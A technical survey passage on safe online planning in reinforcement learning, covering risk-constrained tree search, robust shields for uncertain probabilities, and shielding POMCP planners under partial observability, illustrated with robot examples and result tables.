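Some tree searches estimate the available trade-offs between reward and risk while they plan. They use constrained MDPs, where each step has a cost as well as a reward and the expected total cost must stay below a threshold Δ. If reaching a bad state has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and all other steps have a cost of 0, the expected total cost is the probability of reaching a bad state, so Δ limits that risk.

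*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) stores a curve at each node instead of a single average. The curve shows the highest expected reward for each expected cost. For the robot at the base with three steps left, the curve has two corners. Taking the long way twice and then the short cut earns 9 with no risk within the three steps. Taking the short cut first earns 9.5 on average, not counting any penalty, with a risk of 0.05. Choosing randomly between the two plans gives the points between the corners.

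If the threshold is 0.02, the planner mixes the plans so that the expected cost is exactly 0.02. It takes the short cut with probability 0.4, for an expected reward of 9.2. It then updates the threshold according to what happens:

| What happens | Probability | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | 0.6 | 0 |
| Short cut, then corridor | 0.36 | 0 |
| Short cut, then ramp | 0.04 | 0.5 |

The new thresholds average 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, the same as the old threshold. In general, Kurečka and colleagues prove that their update never raises the expected threshold, after counting costs already incurred. The search uses the same rule inside its tree, with an exploration bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The planner applies the rule again after each real step.

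Two earlier search algorithms update the threshold less reliably. RAMCP first searches for reward without regard to cost, then solves a linear program to meet the threshold. Its update can raise the expected threshold, sometimes so much that the limit effectively stops constraining the planner. CC-POMCP turns cost into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight during the search. Its update can produce a threshold that no strategy can meet in the state the system reaches.

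Kurečka and colleagues compared Threshold UCT, CC-POMCP and RAMCP on grids with gold and traps and on a traffic model of Manhattan with about 10²¹ states. In Manhattan, the planner earned a reward for each maintenance job and incurred a cost of 0.1 for each accepted job it finished late. Threshold UCT kept its average cost within the threshold in about 74% of the Manhattan settings, and a statistical test indicated that its expected cost was at most 0.05 above the threshold in all of them. CC-POMCP met the threshold more often, but it did so by refusing almost all jobs, and its reward was up to ten times lower. On the large grids with thresholds above zero, RAMCP met the threshold in at most half of the settings, compared with 80% to 100% for Threshold UCT.

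This method fits online planning better than any of the shields because it needs only a simulator and computes its trade-offs from the current state, but its guarantee is weaker. If some strategy meets the threshold Δ, then for any ε > 0, enough iterations per decision bring the expected cost down to at most Δ + ε, but the theorem does not give the number needed for a given problem. A short search may never have sampled the ramp, and it treats zero cost as possible at any newly added node. So even with a threshold of zero, the method does not provide the certainty that game advice does.

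Other tree searches limit how bad the worst outcomes are instead of how often a bad state occurs. *Beyond Expected Values* and similar work use conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

*Beyond Expected Values* (2026) proves that the error of such a search at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of iterations. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* describes a method by Zhang and colleagues that sets a limit on this measure and enforces it with an adjustable penalty. For the robot, the measure depends on both the probability of a fall and the penalty D for it, so a limit on the measure does not replace a limit on the probability.

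### When the probabilities are uncertain

A limit above zero depends on the exact probabilities, which the safety game could ignore. If they come from data, a shield has to allow for errors in the estimates. The usual method replaces each probability with an interval around its estimate. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality to extend the interval on each side by

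√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

where N is the number of times the data contain the action in that state, and δ is the accepted probability of error for one transition. They assume that the possible transitions are known.

The robot's model has eight transitions, so δ is 0.1/8 = 0.0125 for 90% confidence in all the intervals together. Suppose the data contain 1,000 short cuts, 100 of which led over the ramp and the edge, and that the estimates equal the true probabilities. The interval for landing on the ramp runs from 0.05 to 0.15, and the one for falling at the edge from 0.34 to 0.66. Together they give a range of about 0.017 to 0.099 for the risk of one short cut, whose true value is 0.05.

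With a limit of 0.06 per decision, a robust shield blocks the short cut because it uses the worst case in the intervals, while an optimistic shield uses the best case and permits it. Brorholt and colleagues, who recompute the shield while the agent learns, describe a dilemma between the two. A robust shield may block the actions whose probabilities the agent needs to learn, so the intervals stay wide. An optimistic shield lets the agent collect these data, but at an unknown risk. The robot would fall about 50 times in 1,000 short cuts.

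Galesloot and colleagues avoid the dilemma by using a fixed set of existing data and always assuming the worst case. With high probability, every action their shield permits leaves the agent able to stay within the limit from the current state onward. They tested the shield on four tasks, with 1,000 repetitions each, using methods that improve an existing strategy from data. In a small Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, whatever the amount of data. The shield generally helped most when data were scarce.

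A tree search can use either of these shields as selection advice, since each gives a set of actions for every state. But to keep the computation manageable, both leave out the risk the agent has already taken. So, as with the δ-shield, the robot could use up the same allowance on every visit to the base.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine uncertain probabilities with the safety level, which they call a "violation budget". The agent again divides its budget among the possible next states, but now the average must stay within the current budget for all probabilities consistent with the data. They prove that the shield admits exactly the strategies that keep the limit in the worst case. If the true probabilities are among those considered, which holds with a chosen confidence, the real system keeps the limit too.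 In their experiments, shields that relied on single estimates sometimes broke the limit, while the robust shields kept it and permitted higher rewards as the data grew.

Caution about the probabilities can greatly reduce the reward. With a total risk limit of 0.1 and the intervals from 1,000 short cuts, the robot may take only one short cut, because its worst-case risk is 0.099, nearly the whole limit. With exact probabilities, the robot may take two. With intervals computed in this way, permitting the second would require data on about 230,000 short cuts.

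## Planning when the state is partly hidden

Every method so far requires knowing the current state. With a noisy position sensor, a robot's state may only be narrowed down to several possibilities. A safety game can still provide advice, but each position in the game is then a set of possible states.

### Beliefs and belief supports

The usual model is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), which extends an MDP with a finite set of observations and a probability O(s, z) of receiving observation z in state s. After each action, the controller receives an observation instead of the state, so its strategy can depend only on the history of actions and observations.

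A belief b assigns each state its probability given the history. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, z) · Σ P(s, a)(s′) · b(s) / Pr(z)

The sum runs over all states s, and Pr(z) is the probability of observing z after taking a. The belief support is the set of states to which b gives a positive probability, or in other words, the states the system may be in. Its update needs no probabilities:

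Next(B, a, z) = { s′ : O(s′, z) > 0 and P(s, a)(s′) > 0 for some s in B }

Suppose the delivery robot is in fog at one of two forks that look the same, one at the mill and one at the bridge. At the mill, the left path is safe and the right path can end in a fall. At the bridge, only the right path is safe. Both forks are in the winning region of the ordinary safety game, because a robot that knows where it is can take the safe path. But a robot with the support {mill, bridge} has no path that is safe at both forks, so either choice can end in a fall.

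A list of safe actions for each state is therefore not enough, because the robot needs an action that is safe in every state of its support, and it must have such an action again after every observation that may follow. If it can stop and read a signpost, doing so is safe at both forks and leaves only one state in the support. In the game, the robot may then read the sign but may not take either path until it has done so.

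### Solving the game over supports

In the new game, the controller picks an action a, the environment picks a possible observation z, and the support B changes to Next(B, a, z). A support is bad if it contains a bad state. The controller always knows the current support, so the deletion method works as before:

W₀ = the supports that contain no bad state

Wᵢ₊₁ = { B in Wᵢ : some action a has Next(B, a, z) in Wᵢ for every possible z }

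When no risk is allowed, the safe actions depend only on which states are possible (the support of the belief). A robot that is 99.99% sure it is at the mill therefore has the same safe actions as one that considers both forks equally likely. A risk limit above zero is much harder to handle. According to *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015), no algorithm can compute or even approximate the best probability of reaching a goal for POMDPs in general.

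Supports are difficult to work with because there can be so many of them. When n states produce the same observation, they can form 2ⁿ − 1 supports. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, report about 1.1 billion supports for a maze with 37 states and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ for one with 65. The number depends mainly on how many states share an observation. A pursuit task with 4,232 states has only about 110 million supports because its 2,202 observations distinguish most of the states.

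The program by Junges and colleagues uses a solver for logical formulas to look for a simple strategy that wins from some supports, without listing the supports. It adds this strategy to the model as a shortcut that later strategies can take, and searches again until it finds nothing new. It needs to store only the largest winning supports, because every subset of a winning support is also winning. The union of two winning supports may not be winning, as the forks show.

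This search can miss winning supports but never includes a losing one. It took 2 seconds for the 37-state maze and about 12 minutes for a task with 13,021 states. Storm, working on the full model of supports, took 6 seconds for the 37-state maze and ran out of memory on the 65-state maze.

If positions are real numbers, there can be infinitely many supports. In *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead learn a shorter summary of the history. In their example, a robot must pass through a wall with one door at heights between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3. It measures its height only once, with a sensor that is off by exactly 1 in an unknown direction. The robot can remember the reading, adjust it for later moves, and steer until the adjusted reading is between 1 and 2. Whichever way the sensor was off, the robot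 reaches one of the doors.

The summary has to retain the right details. If the robot stored only that its height was within 1 of the reading, it could not rule out hitting the wall between the doors. Pan and colleagues' tool solved 29 of 30 such games in a median time of 15.6 seconds. It computes a complete strategy in advance and does not optimize rewards.

### A requirement stronger than safety

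Junges and colleagues require the system to reach bad states with probability 0 and a goal with probability 1. As with visible states, every support in their winning region needs a path to the goal that stays inside the region. A shield that only keeps the system in the region does not guarantee that it reaches the goal. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that picking uniformly at random among the allowed actions is enough to reach the goal with probability 1. A planner that picks the action with the highest estimated reward has no such guarantee.

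### POMCP

Silver and Veness adapted Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to hidden states in 2010. Their algorithm, partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), builds a tree of histories. Each node stores the usual count and average, along with a collection of sampled states, called particles, that approximates the belief. Each iteration has the same four stages as ordinary MCTS but starts from a state drawn at random from the particles at the root. At every step, the simulator returns an observation as well as a next state and a reward. The observation determines the next node, which adds the new state to its particles.

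The UCT rule chooses actions using the averages for each history, which combine results from all the states sampled there. The search therefore cannot plan to go left at the mill and right at the bridge unless an observation first distinguishes the two places. After the agent takes a real action, the node for the observation it receives becomes the new root, and that node's particles represent the new belief.

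### A shield for POMCP

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, combine POMCP with the winning regions of Junges and colleagues. They test two ways of applying the shield:

- Prior pruning checks the root before the search. For each action, it simulates one step from every particle and groups the resulting states by observation. If any group is not a winning support, it removes the action.
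- On-the-fly backtracking checks every simulated step. If adding the new state to a node's particles makes them a losing support, the search cuts off the action that led there.

In one example, a robot on a grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. It may be in the second or third cell of a row with an obstacle in the fifth. Moving east could take it from the third cell to the obstacle, so prior pruning removes that action. Backtracking removes the action once a simulation reaches the obstacle.

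Both methods can use one winning region for the whole model or several factored regions for parts of it. In the example grid of four rooms, the factored method first solves the room that contains the goal. It then solves the neighboring rooms, treating exits that lead to winning cells as goals, and repeats this from room to room until nothing changes.

Factoring can miss some winning supports. For example, from one cell, the robot may have to step back into the previous room and try the doorway again until it lands in the right place. This works with probability 1 in the whole model, but these retries cross the boundary between two rooms, so neither room's calculation includes them.

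*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds a shield for a learning agent out of separate parts. Each part checks the states the agent might be in within its own area, and the agent may take only actions that all the parts allow. For a maze with 257 states, this cut the computing time from 6,314 to 1,504 seconds. For a pursuit task with 49,235 states, it took 4,601 seconds, while computing a shield for the whole model at once ran out of time.

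The safety theorem guarantees that no allowed sequence of actions reaches a bad state, but not that an allowed action always remains. If the mill and the bridge belonged to different parts, one shield would allow only left and the other only right, so the robot would have no allowed action.

### Safety, reward and running time

Sheng and colleagues tested POMCP on three kinds of grid. In Obstacle, the robot has to avoid fixed obstacles. In Refuel, it also has to avoid running out of energy, and in Rocksample it must not collect dangerous rocks. The robot gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each move. POMCP ran 40,000 simulations for each decision and started with 10,000 particles.

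The table shows average returns over ten runs. "Root" means prior pruning and "search" means backtracking. A dash means the program could not compute the winning region within an hour.

| Task (states) | No shield | Unsafe visits per run, no shield | One region, root | One region, search | Factored, root | Factored, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (37) | 979 | 1.0 | 930 | 968 | 922 | 969 |
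| Obstacle (65) | 972 | 2.0 | 977 | 980 | 963 | 980 |
| Obstacle (82) | 974 | 1.9 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel (272) | 861 | 20.4 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel (470) | 742 | 40.0 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel (1,081) | −199 | 192.1 | – | – | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample (4,157) | 1,001 | 0.7 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocksample (37,000) | 1,013 | 0.5 | – | – | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rocksample (1.2 million) | 1,008 | 1.9 | – | – | −119 | 540 |

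None of the shielded runs visited an unsafe state. But ten safe runs are weak evidence on their own, because they are compatible with a risk of up to 26% per run at 95% confidence.

Backtracking earned higher returns than prior pruning in every comparison, probably because, as in the two-depot example, a search restricted only at the root counts rewards from paths that the shield will later block. The negative returns suggest that the robot seldom reached the target in those tasks, although it stayed in a region from which it could have.

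In the largest task, safety greatly reduced the return. The best shielded return was 540, compared with 1,008 without a shield. But in the largest Refuel task, the shield with backtracking raised the return from −199 to 934. The unshielded robot was probably stuck with an empty battery for most of the run.

Planning took between 0.09 and 1.54 seconds per step without a shield and between 0.12 and 1.41 seconds with one. Backtracking with one region more than doubled the time in the largest Obstacle grid, from 0.13 to 0.32 seconds. Pruning cut the time in the smallest Refuel task from 0.84 to 0.14 seconds.

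### When the particles miss a possible state

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that an approximate belief can leave out unsafe states. A sample of 10,000 particles has a 37% chance of missing a state whose probability is one in 10,000. Later beliefs can contain far fewer particles, because the new root keeps only states from simulations that match the real action and observation. If only 20 simulations match, the new belief has about a 36% chance of missing a state whose probability is 5%.

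Omitting a possible state from the particles can only make the shield more permissive, since every subset of a winning support is winning. If all the particles are at the mill, the shield allows the left path, even though the robot may be at the bridge. Prior pruning can also miss a rare outcome of an action, because it simulates only one step from each particle. Sheng and colleagues mention the risk only for prior pruning, but backtracking also checks only sampled states.

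The planner can avoid this problem by keeping the particles for estimating reward and separately tracking the exact support, the set of states the system could be in, for safety. It starts with every possible initial state and applies the Next rule after each action and observation. Including extra states in the set is safe, though it may rule out more actions, but omitting a possible state can permit a fatal action.

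### A guaranteed payoff

An earlier extension of POMCP, presented in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)* (Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues, 2016), tracked the exact support. It maximizes the expected payoff among strategies that earn at least a threshold t on every possible run. A reward i steps from now is discounted to γⁱ times its value, for a number γ below 1.

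Their method first solves a game over supports to find the payoff that the controller can guarantee from each:

value(B) = max over a of min over z of [ r(B, a) + γ · value(Next(B, a, z)) ]

The exact calculation assumes that the controller can observe its rewards, so that action a earns the same reward, r(B, a), in every state of the support B. During planning, each node of the tree stores its exact support and the payoff still needed. The needed payoff starts at t, and after a reward r it becomes (needed payoff − r)/γ. An action is allowed if, for every possible next support, the action's reward plus γ times that support's value is at least the needed payoff.

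In one example, a robot mines ore that is of type 1 with probability 0.9 and of type 2 with probability 0.1. Mining the ore gives a reward of 100, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The drill for the right type succeeds at once, but the drill for the wrong type ruins everything. A slower safe mode succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise changes nothing. The robot can also test the ore, which takes one step and reveals the type.

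Using the type 1 drill immediately has the highest expected payoff, 45, but may earn nothing. With a threshold of 5, the robot cannot use either drill before testing. Its other options are as follows.

| Failed attempts in safe mode | Payoff still needed | Guaranteed if it uses safe mode | Guaranteed if it tests the ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 12.5 | 25 |

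The robot can therefore try the safe mode twice and must then test the ore. This plan's expected payoff is 37, and its payoff is always at least 6.25. The belief is the same in all three rows, so a planner that tracked only the belief could not follow the plan.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if t is achievable at the start, every run earns at least t, however badly the particles represent the belief. A shield against bad states could use the same design, replacing the payoff values with the winning region.

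On a rock-sampling task with 10,207 states, the advance calculation took 184 seconds and each decision took 0.8 seconds. The average payoff stayed around 15.7 for thresholds up to 6 and fell to 11.3 for thresholds above 6.5. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018), the paper on the RAMCP algorithm, relaxes the guarantee by requiring the payoff to reach the threshold only with a chosen probability.

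### When no action is safe in every possible state

An exact support can be so large that it has no safe action. A planner may then have to accept some risk, which it can measure from the belief. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, use winning supports to derive rewards for POMCP. Their planner finds the most probable winning support inside the current support and treats its probability as the guaranteed chance of success. It can also keep exploring if more information might raise this chance.

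If the robot in the fog believes with probability 0.9 that it is at the mill, going left is guaranteed to be safe with probability 0.9. The 0.1 for the bridge can't be added, because no single strategy is safe at both forks. Zhou and colleagues call this the "common policy issue". In a small test, an earlier method that ignored it reported a success probability of 1 and achieved 0, while their method guaranteed at least 0.8. Like Chatterjee's group, they compute the exact support from the history. Their planner handled models with up to 43,200 states, but in one of the largest tasks its success probability was 0.

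Supports are often large when a neural network interprets camera images, because the network may occasionally confuse almost any two states. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, argue that shields based on supports can be too conservative to use in such systems. They use labeled data to estimate an interval for each error rate, and track a set of beliefs that contains every belief consistent with these intervals. Their shield allows an action if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the set.

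For example, suppose that the probability of being in state 1 rather than state 2 is between 0.4 and 0.6. In state 1, the next observation has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and in state 2 between 0.2 and 0.4. After this observation, the probability of state 1 is at least

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and at most 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 passes if the required probability is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6. The resulting guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds with high probability over the data. Scarbro and Mangal found the full method too slow for their largest models. A faster version based on sampling handles larger ones but lacks the guarantee.

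### Shields around moving people

The shields described so far depend on knowing in advance what can happen, which is difficult when a robot moves among pedestrians. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) build a new shield at every step from predictions of where people will walk. The robot knows the pedestrians' current positions but knows its own only to within a block of four cells.

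A neural network predicts each person's position for the next three steps. The method compares recent predictions with what happened to judge how far to trust the network. With a target failure rate δ of 0.05, it typically uses the largest of the last 30 errors as a safety margin. It becomes slightly less cautious after each prediction that stays within the margin, and increases its caution by 19 times that amount after each miss. These adjustments balance when one prediction in 20 misses.

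Cells too close to a predicted position, including the margin, count as bad for that step. The planner then applies the deletion method to the supports the robot can reach within three steps, and POMCP backs out of actions that lead to a losing support.

Sheng and colleagues prove that, averaged over time, the robot keeps the required distance with probability at least 1 − δ. This limits the share of time the robot is unsafe, but not the probability that a journey includes an unsafe moment. The proof assumes that the robot's beliefs are nearly perfect and that its belief is winning at every step, although a crowd closing in could leave it without a safe action.

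The tests used recorded pedestrian movements from three places. The table shows results for the largest crowd in each place, averaged over 100 runs. "Safe" is the share of time the robot kept a distance of at least half a cell.

| Data set (people) | Safe, no shield | Safe, shield without margin | Safe, shield with margin | Travel time, no shield | Travel time, shield with margin | Closest approach with margin |
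|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH (65) | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% | 21.2 s | 22.6 s | 0.42 cells |
| Hotel (55) | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% | 20.2 s | 20.3 s | 0.60 cells |
| GC (200) | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% | 39.6 s | 74.3 s | 0.25 cells |

The shield with the margin met the 95% target in all nine settings tested, while the version without it fell short in five. Planning took slightly longer, at 0.35 seconds per step instead of 0.28. In the densest crowd, however, the shielded robot needed almost twice as long to reach its destination. Its closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.25 cells, half the required distance, which means many journeys included at least one violation even though the robot kept the required distance 95.1% of the time.
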